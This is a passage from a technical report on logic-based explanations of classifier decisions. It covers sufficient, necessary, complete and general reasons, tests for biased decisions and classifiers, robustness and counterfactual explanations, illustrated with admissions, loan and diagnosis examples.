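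$$(\neg E\vee F\vee\neg R)\wedge(\neg E\vee\neg F\vee\neg G)\wedge(\neg E\vee\neg F\vee\neg W)\wedge(\neg G\vee\neg R\vee\neg W).$$

The classifier rejects everyone who failed the exam, has applied before and does not come from a rich hometown, whatever their GPA and work experience. Deleting F and every literal about G and W leaves

$$(\neg E\vee\neg F)\wedge\neg R.$$

The population therefore has two sufficient reasons, (not-E, not-R) and (not-F, not-R). Each is a minimal set of the *stated* characteristics that guarantees rejection, so the definition for single instances applies here unchanged.

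A population's sufficient reasons are also exactly those that all its members share. Any characteristic common to every member must be in the population's description, because the members differ on everything else, and whether a set of characteristics is minimal depends only on the classifier. The members of a decided population therefore always share at least one sufficient reason. Greg and Susan can never belong to the same decided population, because the only characteristic they share is that they passed the exam, and the classifier rejects some applicants who passed.

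### The REASONX objection

State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, argue that sufficient reasons are "not equipped to handle under-specified instances". The REASONX tool explains decision trees by solving systems of linear constraints, and it lets users leave a feature unspecified or give only a range for it. State and colleagues object that different ways of filling in the missing values may lead to different predictions. Their example is a tree that predicts class 1 if $x_2\ge 1$ and class 0 otherwise. If we know only that $x_1=2$, either prediction is possible.

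The objection is correct only for undecided populations, like the one in the example, where the missing values leave the decision open. But State and colleagues apply it to under-specified instances in general, although Darwiche and Marquis had defined reasons five years earlier for decided populations, where the missing values cannot change the decision.

Even then, an explanation may be possible. In *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023) let the prediction be a *set* of classes. A sufficient reason is then a minimal set of known characteristics that guarantees a class in that set. Their main example is a decision tree that diagnoses dengue fever from six measurements and has four possible verdicts, two of which favour dengue. For a patient whose temperature and neutrophil count are unknown, only those two verdicts remain possible.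 The patient's platelet count and white blood cell count are enough to guarantee one of them, as are the platelet count and the hematocrit (the proportion of red cells in the blood).

The deletion procedure still works, but it starts from the known characteristics instead of the full instance. We can extend the complete reason too, by joining the class formulas of the acceptable classes with "or" and applying the operator to the result. Asking for less precision can also shorten an explanation. Béjar and colleagues took one path through each of five trees trained on public data sets, and chose a set of acceptable classes for each. The paths tested between four and seven features, but one or two were enough to guarantee an acceptable class. In a tree that predicts students' grades, a single feature guaranteed a predicted grade of at least 14.

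Béjar and colleagues exclude cases in which every class remains possible, such as the one-test tree. Guaranteeing that the prediction will be either 0 or 1 requires no facts, so the sufficient reason would be empty. REASONX gives a more useful answer here. It returns two rules: the tree predicts class 1 if $x_2\ge 1$ and class 0 if $x_2<1$. In effect, it splits the undecided population into two decided ones. The theory of sufficient reasons can explain each of those with the same conditions as REASONX, but it has no step that proposes the split.

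On larger trees the two approaches can differ, because a REASONX rule follows a path through the tree and may include conditions that the decision did not need. State and colleagues accept this, partly because an instance can have several minimal sets, which they consider ambiguous. A decision has only one complete reason, so this ambiguity does not arise.

Another of their examples shows a limitation unrelated to missing values. A tree predicts that a cup of water is liquid if $0<T_1+T_2<100$, where $T_1$ is the room temperature and $T_2$ is the extra warmth from a heater, both in degrees Celsius. When $T_1=-10$ and $T_2=20$, neither value alone guarantees the prediction, so the only sufficient reason is the pair of exact values, and the complete reason is the whole instance. REASONX reports the condition on the sum, which is much more general and easier to understand. The complete reason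 cannot express this condition because each of its literals concerns a single feature.

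## What else follows from the complete reason: flips, bias and robustness

Greg's complete reason, $E\wedge(\neg F\vee W)$, also shows what would have got him rejected. Its prime implicates are the clauses "E" and "not-F or W". Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call the prime implicates of a complete reason the *necessary reasons* for the decision. An applicant violates a clause by making every literal in it false. Greg would violate the first by failing the exam, and the second by being a first-time applicant with no work experience. Either change would lead to rejection if the rest of his application stayed the same.

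Making only half of the second change would not alter the decision. The classifier would still admit Greg if he were a first-time applicant with work experience, or if he had applied before and had no work experience.

### Why violating a necessary reason flips the decision

Take any clause built from Greg's characteristics. His complete reason is his sufficient reasons joined by "or", so it implies the clause exactly when every one of them does. A sufficient reason implies the clause exactly when the two have a characteristic in common. This leaves two cases:

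- If the clause has nothing in common with some sufficient reason, that reason survives any change to the clause's features, and the classifier still admits Greg.
- If the clause has something in common with every sufficient reason, the rest of Greg's application contains no complete sufficient reason. It therefore does not guarantee admission, and some change to the clause's features gets him rejected.

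So a clause of Greg's characteristics is an implicate of his complete reason exactly when some change to its features can flip the decision. A prime implicate is a minimal such clause, so a flip must change all of its features. If changing only some of them were enough, those features would form a stronger implicate. Yes/no features can all be changed in only one way, so that change flips the decision. Features with more than two values can change in several ways, and some of these changes may not flip the decision. The general reason addresses this problem.

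The guarantee assumes that nothing else changes. Susan violates Greg's second necessary reason, since she is a first-time applicant without work experience, but the classifier admits her because she also has a high GPA. Darwiche and Ji call such reasons "necessary" because anyone who violates one of Greg's either gets a different decision or gets the same decision for a different reason.

Two flips can also cancel each other out. Darwiche and Hirth give the rule $(X\wedge Y\wedge Z)\vee(\neg X\wedge\neg Y\wedge Z)$ and an instance in which all three features are true. Changing any one of them flips the decision, but changing both X and Y does not. A bank might have such a rule if it required a valid passport (Z) and the same surname on the passport and the bank card. A customer with her married name on both the passport (X) and the card (Y) would fail the check if she changed the name on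 only one, but pass if she changed both.

### Sufficient and necessary reasons determine each other

The argument above gives a way to find the necessary reasons from the sufficient ones. Greg's sufficient reasons are {E, not-F} and {E, W}. A set that shares at least one member with each of them is a *hitting set*. The minimal hitting sets are {E} and {not-F, W}, which are Greg's two necessary reasons.

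We can also derive the sufficient reasons from the necessary ones. A set of Greg's characteristics guarantees admission exactly when every change that flips the decision alters at least one of them, so the set must share a member with every necessary reason. The minimal sets that do this are {E, not-F} and {E, W}, which are the sufficient reasons.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, 2026) credit this duality to *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska, Asher and Marques-Silva, 2020). The 2020 paper called the minimal flipping sets *contrastive explanations*, and Darwiche and Ji later proved that these are the prime implicates of the complete reason. Ji and Darwiche reserve *contrastive explanation* for changes that lead to a specified other class, and this report does the same from here on.

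Either list can be much longer than the other. The applicant who met each of ten requirements in two ways had 1,024 sufficient reasons but only ten necessary reasons, one for each requirement. Conversely, a decision with ten non-overlapping sufficient reasons of two characteristics each has 1,024 necessary reasons.

Darwiche and Hirth used the term "necessary reason" differently when they introduced it in 2020. They called a characteristic necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, and the set of all such characteristics the *necessary property* of the decision. If the necessary property was also the decision's only sufficient reason, they called it the "necessary reason". In the 2020 sense, Susan's necessary reason is (E, G) and Greg has none. In the 2022 sense, used here, Susan has two necessary reasons, "E" and "G", because losing either would get her rejected.

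### "Because" and "even if"

A plain "because" applies only to decisions with a single sufficient reason, such as Susan's admission. Darwiche and Hirth extend this to statements about what would have happened otherwise, and illustrate them with a slightly more generous classifier. It has a fifth feature, R, for coming from a rich hometown, which is another way to meet the second requirement:

$$E\wedge(\neg F\vee G\vee W\vee R)$$

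Susan does come from a rich hometown, so under this rule she has two sufficient reasons, (E, G) and (E, R), and her complete reason is $E\wedge(G\vee R)$. A plain "because" no longer applies to her. But if she had a low GPA, (E, R) would be her only sufficient reason. So Susan would get in *even if* her GPA were low, *because* of her exam result and her rich hometown.

In general, a decision holds "even if" some characteristics were reversed "because" of $\tau$ when $\tau$ is a set of characteristics of the original instance and is also the complete reason for the decision on the altered instance. Both instances then contain $\tau$, and since $\tau$ guarantees the decision, both get the same decision.

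The definition also works for rejections. Jackie failed the exam, has applied before, has a low GPA and has work experience. The original classifier would reject her even if she had a high GPA, because she failed the exam.

Some true "even if" statements can't be completed with a "because" that simply lists facts. Greg would still get in if he had a high GPA, but he would then have three sufficient reasons, (E, not-F), (E, G) and (E, W), and no single one would be *the* reason. The "because" has to give the complete reason, which is that he passed the exam and met the second requirement in at least one of three ways.

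### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

A *protected feature* is one that a decision should not depend on, such as gender or ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision *biased* if changing only protected features could flip it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. A sufficient reason with no protected features would guarantee the decision however those features changed. If there is no such reason, the unprotected characteristics do not guarantee the decision on their own, so some change to the protected features flips it. By the duality, a decision is also biased exactly when it has a necessary reason made up only of protected features.

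Their example is a classifier that admits applicants who have a high GPA (G) and meet at least one of three other conditions: passing the exam, being male (M), or coming from a rich hometown (R). Bob has a high GPA, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. The sufficient reasons for admitting him are (G, M) and (G, R). If M and R are both protected, the decision is biased, although no single protected feature appears in both reasons. An auditor who changed only Bob's gender or only his hometown would see no effect. Changing both would get him rejected, because "M or R" is a necessary reason.

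Darwiche and Ji have a simpler case, which uses a different admissions rule with the same five features. Luna passed the exam, has applied before, has a high GPA and work experience, and comes from a rich hometown. Her complete reason is

$$R\wedge(E\vee G)\wedge(E\vee W)\wedge(\neg F\vee G\vee W).$$

R is a clause by itself, so changing only her hometown can flip the decision. If she did not come from a rich hometown, the classifier would reject her because of that fact combined with her previous application.

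If R is protected, the decision to admit Susan under the rule $E\wedge(\neg F\vee G\vee W\vee R)$ is not biased, because her sufficient reason (E, G) does not include R. She would have been admitted wherever she came from. But her other reason, (E, R), proves that the *classifier* is biased, meaning that it makes a biased decision on at least one possible applicant.

The proof relies on (E, R) being minimal. Since E alone does not guarantee admission, the classifier must reject some applicant who passed the exam. That applicant cannot come from a rich hometown, because E and R together guarantee admission. If we change only the hometown, the applicant has both E and R, so the classifier admits them. Here the pair consists of two first-time applicants who passed the exam and have neither a high GPA nor work experience. The classifier admits the one from a rich hometown and rejects the other.

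The same argument applies to any sufficient reason that contains a protected feature, so a single decision can expose a biased classifier, even if the decision itself is fair. But not every decision reveals the bias. When this classifier rejects someone from a rich hometown who failed the exam, the only sufficient reason is "not-E", so an auditor learns nothing about how the classifier uses R.

Both tests work directly on the complete reason, without a list of sufficient reasons. The test for a biased decision sets every unprotected literal to true. Susan's formula $E\wedge(G\vee R)$ then becomes true regardless of $R$, so the decision is unbiased. Bob's formula $G\wedge(M\vee R)$ becomes $M\vee R$, which can be false, so the decision is biased. The test for a biased classifier compares the formula with $R$ true and with $R$ false. Susan's formula becomes $E$ when $R$ is true and $E\wedge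 G$ when $R$ is false, and this difference proves that the classifier is biased.

An incomplete list of sufficient reasons can give the wrong answer. The woman with good credit, a job and savings had two sufficient reasons for her loan, (credit, job) and (credit, savings), and the second does not appear in the lender's rule. If employment were a protected feature, an auditor who knew only about (credit, job) would wrongly call the decision biased.

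The test changes only the protected features, so it cannot detect discrimination that works through the other features. The original four-feature rule has no input for hometown, so by this definition it can never be biased about it. Yet if applicants from rich hometowns have higher GPAs because their parents pay for tutors, the rule may still favour them. Darwiche and Hirth list zip code among their examples of protected features, so an auditor can treat a known proxy for ethnicity or wealth as protected. This is harder to do with GPA, because a college has good reason to use it.

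The test also does not measure how much bias there is. A classifier counts as biased if it would decide differently for a single possible pair of applicants who differ only in protected features, even if nobody like them ever applies. A classifier that turns away thousands of people because of their hometown gets the same label. Telling these two classifiers apart requires data about who applies, which the class formula does not contain.

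### Aiming for a particular class

With more than two classes, a flip can lead to a class the person doesn't want. Darwiche considers a lender that can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline. A customer who has been offered a small loan wants to know how to get a large one, but a necessary reason for the lender's decision may describe a change that gets her declined.

The solution is to merge the classes she does not want, "small loan" and "declined", by joining their formulas with "or". We then compute the complete reason for her membership of the merged class. That reason's prime implicates are the contrastive explanations for a large loan, because a large loan is the only outcome outside the merged class.

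Suppose the lender declines everyone without a steady job (J), gives a small loan to those with a job but no collateral (C), and gives a large loan to those with both. Our customer has a job and no collateral. The complete reason for her small loan is "J and not-C", so either losing her job or acquiring collateral would change the decision. To explain why she did *not* get a large loan, we merge the other two outcomes into one class, whose formula is "not-J or not-C". Since she has a job, not-J is false and drops out. The complete reason is therefore "not-C", and the only contrastive explanation is to acquire collateral.

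Random forests need a small adjustment because their votes can tie. Ji and Darwiche negate the formula for the target class instead of merging the other classes, so that reaching a tie counts as success. Merging "small loan" and "declined" would put an application tied between a large and a small loan in the unwanted class, and so miss a change that moves the customer into that tie. The two methods are equivalent when classes never overlap.

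### Robustness

The *robustness* of a decision is the smallest number of features that must change to flip it, which is the length of its shortest necessary reason. The decision to admit Greg has robustness 1, because failing the exam would be enough to flip it. The same is true of every admission under this rule. The decision to reject an applicant who fails both the exam and the second requirement has robustness 2, because she would have to meet both to be admitted.

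Ji and Darwiche compute robustness directly from the complete reason, provided that the two sides of each "or" share no features. A single literal counts as 1. For "and", they take the smaller of the two sides' values, because making either side false is enough. For "or", they add the two values, because both sides must become false. Greg's formula gives $\min(1,\,1+1)=1$.

They applied this to random forests trained on 19 public data sets, with between 4 and 34 features, and tested up to 100 decisions on each. The average robustness ranged from 1.00 to 1.90, so on every data set, flipping a decision required changing fewer than two features on average. On three of the data sets the average was exactly 1.00, so each decision they tested could be flipped by changing one feature. Even on the data set with 34 features, the average was only 1.73.

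Other kinds of model give similar results. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions on 21 data sets, including several of the same ones. The minimal flips they found changed an average of 1.97 features for boosted trees (another kind of tree ensemble) and 2.06 for small neural networks, with a median of 1 for both. They searched by deletion, which finds minimal sets but not always the shortest, so the true robustness may be lower than these figures but not higher.

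These figures may be less alarming than they sound, because robustness counts how many features change and ignores how far they move. Raising an income from 20,000 to 20,001 and raising it to a million both count as one change. Some features also should be decisive, like the entrance exam in the admissions rule. A robustness of 1 is more concerning when the change is tiny or the feature should hardly matter, but the average doesn't show how often either is true.

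### Which counterfactual explanations the complete reason yields

A necessary reason is a kind of *counterfactual explanation*, an account of how a decision could have been different. Researchers use that term for several things, which Amgoud and Cooper (2026) try to distinguish in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. They start from nine properties that an explanation method might have, such as always returning an answer or citing only characteristics of the instance. They work out which of these properties are compatible and identify five types of counterfactual.

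Their types take two forms. A "necessary" counterfactual names something that is true of the instance and whose absence would change the decision. A "sufficient" one names something whose presence would change it. This second label is easy to misread, because their "sufficient reasons" are sufficient for a *different* decision, whereas Greg's sufficient reasons guarantee the one he got. For Greg and the original four-feature rule, the minimal examples of each type are as follows:

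| Type in Amgoud and Cooper | Meaning for Greg's admission | Minimal examples | Does his complete reason yield it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Characteristics that every admitted applicant has | {E} | No |
| Sceptical necessary | Characteristics of Greg that would get him rejected if they all changed, in whatever way, and nothing else did | {E}, {not-F, W} | Yes |
| Global sufficient | Characteristics that get anyone rejected | {not-E}, {F, not-G, not-W} | No |
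| Sceptical sufficient | Characteristics that Greg lacks and that get anyone rejected | {not-E} | No |
| Credulous sufficient | Characteristics that Greg lacks and that would get him rejected if nothing else changed | {not-E}, {F, not-W} | Yes |

The minimal sceptical necessary reasons are Greg's necessary reasons, and the minimal credulous sufficient reasons describe the same two flips by their new values. With yes/no features, the two types carry the same information because each feature has only one other value. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an answer, take that answer only from the instance, and ensure that every way of changing it flips the decision. Necessary reasons meet all three conditions when the features are yes/no, so the conditions conflict only when some features have more than two values.

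The complete reason cannot yield the other three types because they depend on applicants whose decisions are unrelated to Greg's. Suppose a stricter college ignores GPA and admits applicants who meet the condition "E and (not-F or W)". Greg's complete reason is the same there as at the original college. But the stricter college rejects every first-time applicant without work experience, while the original may still admit one with a high GPA. We therefore cannot determine from Greg's complete reason whether {F, not-W} is a global or sceptical sufficient reason.

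The global necessary type fails in a similar way. Suppose the original college made an exception and admitted applicants who are Greg's opposite in all four features, without the exam. Then not all admitted applicants would have passed the exam, but Greg's complete reason would not change. These three types have to come from the class formulas themselves. For example, the minimal global sufficient reasons against admission are the prime implicants of the rejection formula.

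Ignatiev and colleagues take their account of counterfactuals from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who held that "if A had been the case, B would have been" is true when B holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. Applied to classifiers, this account leads to a *closest-world* explanation, which joins with "or" all the nearest instances that get a different decision. If distance is the number of features changed and all features are yes/no, these instances correspond to the shortest necessary reasons, as Darwiche and Ji had observed about closest counterfactuals in general. The complete reason therefore yields closest-world explanations too. Greg's contains only the failed exam. It omits the flip through F and W, which takes two changes.

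Listing every closest instance can be impractical, since one prediction in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments had 17,697 of them. They therefore propose a *conjunctive* counterfactual, which has three parts: a minimal set of features to change, an altered instance in which changing them has flipped the decision, and a *support*, the set of unchanged features that must keep their values to guarantee the new decision. All other features can then take any value.

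They prove that the minimal sets of features to change are the same as in the necessary reasons, but the support is new. For Greg's second necessary reason, changing F and W gives the rejected application (E, F, not-G, not-W), whose only sufficient reason is (F, not-G, not-W). We changed F and W, so the support is the remaining characteristic, not-G. This means that if Greg had been a first-time applicant without work experience, and his GPA had still been low, the classifier would have rejected him whatever his exam result. The support for his other necessary reason is empty, because the classifier rejects anyone who fails the exam.

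The sufficient reason for the rejection had to contain both changes. If it had omitted one, Greg could have undone that change and still been rejected, so the flip would not have been minimal.

Greg's complete reason left out only his low GPA, because it played no part in his admission, but it would have helped get him rejected. His complete reason is enough to find the flip, but the support comes from the complete reason for the *altered* application, so a conjunctive counterfactual draws on both.

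In the experiments, the supports were fairly large, averaging about 8 features for the boosted trees and 21 for the neural networks. In most cases, the guarantee still covered much more than a single altered instance. On average, 58% of the features could vary freely for the trees and 17% for the networks, though in about a fifth of the network cases no feature could vary at all. Choosing an altered instance further from the boundary between the classes raised the networks' average from 17% to 22%.

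Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their method with DiCE, a popular tool that searches for an altered instance with a different decision and offers no guarantee beyond that instance. Their explanations changed no more features than DiCE's in 87% of cases for the trees and 80% for the networks, and DiCE's changed fewer in the rest.

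## General reasons: features with more than two values

The features in the admissions examples all had two values. When a feature has more, the complete reason can leave out much of what made the decision come out as it did. Darwiche illustrates this with a decision tree that takes a person's age and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) and answers "yes" or "no". The tree compares age with 18 and 40, and BMI with 25, 27 and 30, so only the intervals between those cut-offs matter:

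| Age | BMI under 25 | 25 to under 27 | 27 to under 30 | 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | no | no | no | yes |
| 18 to 39 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 40 or over | no | yes | yes | yes |

A person aged 42 with a BMI of 28 gets a "yes". Neither the age interval nor the BMI interval guarantees that answer alone, so the complete reason just restates both: "aged 40 or over, and BMI from 27 to under 30". This is correct, but it suggests that a BMI below 30 helped, when a higher BMI would also have led to a "yes".

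A more useful answer is "at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25". This is the decision's *general reason*, a concept Ji and Darwiche introduced in 2023.

A complete reason becomes less informative as the model gains more cut-offs. Darwiche mentions random forests whose features end up with thousands of values. An age interval might then span a few weeks, and a reader would learn little more from a complete reason that cites it than from the person's exact age.

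### Literals that the instance implies

The complete reason uses only the instance's own characteristics. The general reason may use any literal that the instance *implies*, meaning any set of values that includes the instance's own. A person aged 42 is "at least 18", so that literal is available, but "under 18" is not. The general reason is the weakest negation-free formula $\Gamma$ that uses only such literals and satisfies

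$$\mathcal{I}\models\Gamma\models\Delta,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the instance and $\Delta$ the class formula. It is unique for the same reason as the complete reason.

For a yes/no feature, an instance implies only one literal, the characteristic itself. The two kinds of reason are therefore the same when every feature has two values, and Greg's general reason is his complete reason.

Ji and Darwiche compute the general reason with a *selection operator*. For a characteristic $x$, it is

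$$\overline{\forall}x\cdot\Delta=\Delta\wedge(\Delta|x).$$

As before, $\Delta|x$ is the class formula with the feature fixed at $x$. A literal about that feature now counts as true if its values include $x$, even if they include others. Applying the operator to all the instance's characteristics, in any order, gives the general reason.

For the 42-year-old, fixing age at "40 or over" leaves the condition "BMI at least 25". Every "yes" cell in the table already meets that condition, so adding it to the class formula removes none of them. Fixing BMI at "27 to under 30" leaves "aged at least 18". Adding that condition removes one of the six "yes" cells, the one for people under 18 with a BMI of 30 or more. The remaining five cells are the general reason.

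The shortcut for clauses joined by "and" also works here, but we keep the remaining literals whole instead of narrowing them to the instance's values. Narrowing them afterwards turns the general reason into the complete reason.

### Which instances satisfy it

The operator is named for how it selects some of the instances in a class. An instance satisfies the 42-year-old's general reason if it gets a "yes" and would still get one after we reset any of its features to the 42-year-old's values. The complete reason is stricter, because the instance must still get a "yes" however we change the features on which it differs from the 42-year-old.

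A 30-year-old with a BMI of 35 passes the general test because resetting the age to 42, the BMI to 28 or both still gives a "yes". The same person fails the complete test because changing the age to 10 and the BMI to 20 gives a "no". A ten-year-old with a BMI of 35 fails even the general test because resetting the BMI to 28 gives a "no". The child got a "yes" only because their BMI was at least 30, which is not true of the 42-year-old.

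To see why the test is right, take any formula built with "and" and "or" from literals that are true of the 42-year-old. Resetting someone's feature to the 42-year-old's value can make such a literal true but never false. Anyone who satisfies the formula therefore still satisfies it after any reset and still gets a "yes".

Conversely, suppose someone passes the test. For each feature, we write the literal "either this person's value or the 42-year-old's", leaving the feature out if that allows every value, and we join the literals with "and". The people who satisfy this term are, in effect, exactly those we can reach by resetting some of this person's features to the 42-year-old's values, and all of them get a "yes". The term therefore qualifies under the definition, so it implies the general reason. Since this person satisfies the term, they also satisfy the general reason.

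### From the instance to the class formula

The four descriptions of a decision form a chain, each implying the next:

$$\text{instance}\models\text{complete reason}\models\text{general reason}\models\text{class formula}.$$

The first and last links hold by definition, since the instance satisfies its complete reason and the general reason guarantees the decision. The middle link holds because an instance implies each of its own characteristics. This makes the complete reason one of the candidates for the general reason, and every candidate implies the weakest one, which is the general reason. Ji and Darwiche prove the same link from the selection tests, by showing that a decision that stays the same under all changes to the differing features also stays the same under the particular changes that reset them.

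Another classifier, which detects a disease, shows that each link can be a real step. It answers "yes" only for patients with diabetes, and among them it looks at weight and blood type:

| Weight | Blood types that get a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Overweight | A, B, AB, O |
| Normal | A, B |
| Underweight | A, B, AB |

Nine of the 24 possible patients get a "yes". Rob has diabetes, is underweight and has blood type A. His complete reason is "diabetes and type A", which covers three patients. His general reason requires diabetes, a blood type other than O, and either a weight that is not normal or a blood type of A or B. It covers every patient who gets a "yes" except the overweight diabetic with type O, who would get a "no" if underweight like Rob.

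### Lara's general sufficient reasons

Like Rob, Lara has diabetes and blood type A, but she is overweight. If $D$ stands for diabetes, $W$ for weight and $T$ for blood type, her complete reason is $D\wedge(W{=}\text{over}\,\vee\,T{=}A)$. Her sufficient reasons are its two prime implicants, "diabetes and overweight" and "diabetes and type A".

Her general reason is

$$D\wedge\big[W{=}\text{over}\;\vee\;T\in\{A,B\}\;\vee\;(W\in\{\text{under},\text{over}\}\wedge T\in\{A,B,AB\})\big].$$

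All nine patients who get a "yes" satisfy Lara's general reason, so it is equivalent to the class formula. The operator gives the same result, because fixing any one of her characteristics leaves a condition that every "yes" patient already meets. The richer vocabulary can therefore bring back the answer that Darwiche had rejected as trivial, but only for some members of the class, not including Rob.

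Lara's general reason has three prime implicants:

- diabetes and overweight
- diabetes and blood type A or B
- diabetes, a weight that is not normal, and a blood type other than O

The *general sufficient reasons* are the prime implicants that use a minimal set of features. "Diabetes and overweight" and "diabetes and blood type A or B" qualify. From the second, Lara can learn that type B would have led to the same decision as type A, which she could not learn from her ordinary sufficient reason.

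The longest of the three fails because it uses diabetes, weight and blood type, when diabetes and weight are enough. It is still a prime implicant, since widening any of its literals would make it cover a patient who gets a "no". This cannot happen with yes/no features, where the only way to weaken a term is to drop a feature.

Ji and Darwiche require minimality in features so that general sufficient reasons match the ordinary ones. If we narrow "diabetes and blood type A or B" to Lara's own values, we get "diabetes and type A", which is one of her sufficient reasons. Narrowing the longest term gives her entire description, which is not a sufficient reason. Ji and Darwiche prove that narrowing a general sufficient reason always gives a sufficient reason, and that every sufficient reason arises this way. Two general reasons can narrow to the same sufficient reason. The 42-year-old has only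 one sufficient reason but two general ones, "at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27" and "at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25", which both use age and BMI.

A drawback of the requirement is that it can exclude a broader explanation and keep a narrower one. The excluded term covers six patients, while "diabetes and overweight" covers only four.

It also loses information. Joining Lara's two general sufficient reasons with "or" covers eight patients, one fewer than her general reason. The missing patient is an underweight diabetic with blood type AB, whom only the excluded term covers. Taken together, an instance's general sufficient reasons imply its general reason but may be stronger than it. Ordinary sufficient reasons don't lose information, because joining them with "or" gives exactly the complete reason.

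### Two classifiers that ordinary reasons cannot tell apart

Ji and Darwiche's best argument for the wider vocabulary is a pair of disease classifiers that take age, weight and blood type. Both answer "yes" for a patient who is 55 or over, is overweight and has blood type A. Her sufficient reasons are the same under both classifiers, and so are her necessary reasons. Her general sufficient reasons differ:

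| | Sufficient reasons | General sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 55 or over, type A | 55 or over, type A or B |
| | 55 or over, overweight | 55 or over, overweight |
| Classifier 2 | 55 or over, type A | 55 or over, type A or O |
| | 55 or over, overweight | 55 or over, normal weight or overweight |

The differences matter for other patients. A 60-year-old who is underweight and has type B gets a "yes" from classifier 1 and a "no" from classifier 2. If that person had normal weight and type O instead, the answers would be reversed. A doctor who saw only the ordinary reasons could not tell that the classifiers disagree about anyone.

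### Changes that are certain to flip the decision

Lara's ordinary necessary reasons, the prime implicates of her complete reason, are "diabetes" and "overweight or type A". To violate the second, both her weight and her blood type must change. There are six ways to do this, and the classifier's answers (assuming she still has diabetes) are as follows:

| | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|
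| Underweight | yes | yes | no |
| Normal weight | yes | no | no |

Only three of the six flip the decision. A necessary reason promises that *some* way of violating it works, without saying which.

The *general necessary reasons* are the prime implicates of the general reason that use a minimal set of features. Lara has three:

- diabetes
- overweight, or a blood type other than O
- a weight that is not normal, or blood type A or B

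Now *every* violation flips the decision, as long as we change only the features the clause names. Violating "overweight, or a blood type other than O" means giving Lara type O and making her underweight or normal. Violating "a weight that is not normal, or blood type A or B" means giving her a normal weight and type AB or O. Together, the violations of these two clauses cover exactly the three "no" cells in the table.

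The age and BMI example has the same contrast. One of the 42-year-old's necessary reasons is "BMI from 27 to under 30". A BMI of 32 violates this reason, but the classifier's output is still "yes". The corresponding general necessary reason is "BMI at least 25", and any BMI below 25 changes the output to "no".

The guarantee follows from the selection test and minimality in features. Suppose we violate a general necessary reason by changing only its features, and the decision stays the same. If we then reset some, but not all, of those features to their original values, the resulting instance differs from the original on fewer features than the necessary reason names. If this instance failed the general reason, it would violate some prime implicate of the general reason. Every literal in a prime implicate allows the original value, so the violated prime implicate could name only features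 that still differ. It would then name fewer features than the necessary reason. Minimality rules this out, so the instance satisfies the general reason.

So each partly reset instance satisfies the general reason and gets the original decision. Resetting all the features gives the original instance, which does too. The altered instance therefore passes the selection test, so it satisfies the general reason and every clause the general reason implies. This is a contradiction, because we altered the instance to violate one of those clauses.

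Without minimality, the guarantee can fail completely. Ji and Darwiche construct a classifier with three features, each with three possible values, and an instance in which every feature has value 1. Changing two features can flip the decision, but changing all three never does. One prime implicate of the general reason is "X is 1, or Y is 1, or Z is 1". Violating it requires changing all three features, so none of the eight ways to violate it flips the decision.

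### Small changes to two features

Counting features has a drawback here as well. If the 42-year-old were 39 and had a BMI of 26, the answer would be "no", although either change alone would leave it at "yes". The clause for this flip, "aged at least 40, or BMI at least 27", is a prime implicate of the general reason, but the minimality rule excludes it because it uses two features, while "aged at least 18" and "BMI at least 25" use one each. The general necessary reasons therefore include the flip that takes 25 years off the person's age but exclude the one that takes off three years and two points of BMI.

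Zhang and Darwiche give a medical example in which such a flip matters, although they do not remark on it. A Bayesian network assigns patients one of three disease types, numbered 0 to 2, from their blood pressure, heart rate and CT scan. Blood pressure and heart rate can each be low, normal or high. The network assigns type 2 to a patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan. The complete reason is "high blood pressure, and a normal heart rate or a positive scan". The general reason is

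$$BP\in\{\text{low},\text{high}\}\wedge\big[HR\in\{\text{normal},\text{high}\}\vee(CT\wedge BP{=}\text{high})\big].$$

If the patient's heart rate is normal or high, low blood pressure would support the diagnosis as well as high blood pressure does. The general necessary reasons are "blood pressure is low or high" and "the scan is positive, or the heart rate is normal or high". A third prime implicate, "blood pressure is high, or the heart rate is normal or high", fails the minimality rule.

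That clause describes a real flip, since the diagnosis would change if the patient's blood pressure and heart rate were both low, although neither change alone would be enough. To explain why the diagnosis is not type 0, Zhang and Darwiche compute the general necessary reasons for the merged class "type 1 or type 2", and the clause reappears as one of the three. Normal blood pressure alone takes the patient out of type 2 but not into type 0, so it is no longer a shorter answer. A user who asks only what would change the diagnosis will miss a combination that leads to type 0.

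### Earlier explanations with sets of values

Choi, Shih, Goyanka and Darwiche had already put sets of values into explanations in 2020, when they defined a *general PI-explanation* as a prime implicant of the class formula that is true of the instance. For Lara, this gives all three terms listed above, including the one that names more features than necessary. Ji and Darwiche added the minimality requirement in 2023 to exclude such terms. Which definition is better depends on the purpose, because the 2020 version keeps the underweight patient with type AB, while the 2023 version keeps the match with sufficient reasons.

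Each test on a path through a decision tree restricts a feature to a set of values, which an explanation can use. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) starts with the literals on an instance's path and removes those that the decision does not need, leaving a *path explanation*. This is more informative than an explanation that uses exact values, but it depends on the tree's structure. Two trees that make identical decisions can give different path explanations, whereas general sufficient reasons depend only on the decisions.

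Ji and Darwiche also show that path explanations can miss reasons. In one of their trees, an instance has value 1 for all four features. Its path explanation is "$x_1$ is 1 or 2, $x_2$ is 1 or 2, and $x_3$ is 1". But "$x_1$ is 1, and $x_2$ is 1 or 2" is a general sufficient reason for the same decision, and no path in the tree produces it.

### Inflated explanations

In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) start with an ordinary sufficient reason and expand each feature's value into a set of values. They take the features one at a time and add values to each as long as the decision remains guaranteed. When no more values can be added, the result is an *inflated explanation*.

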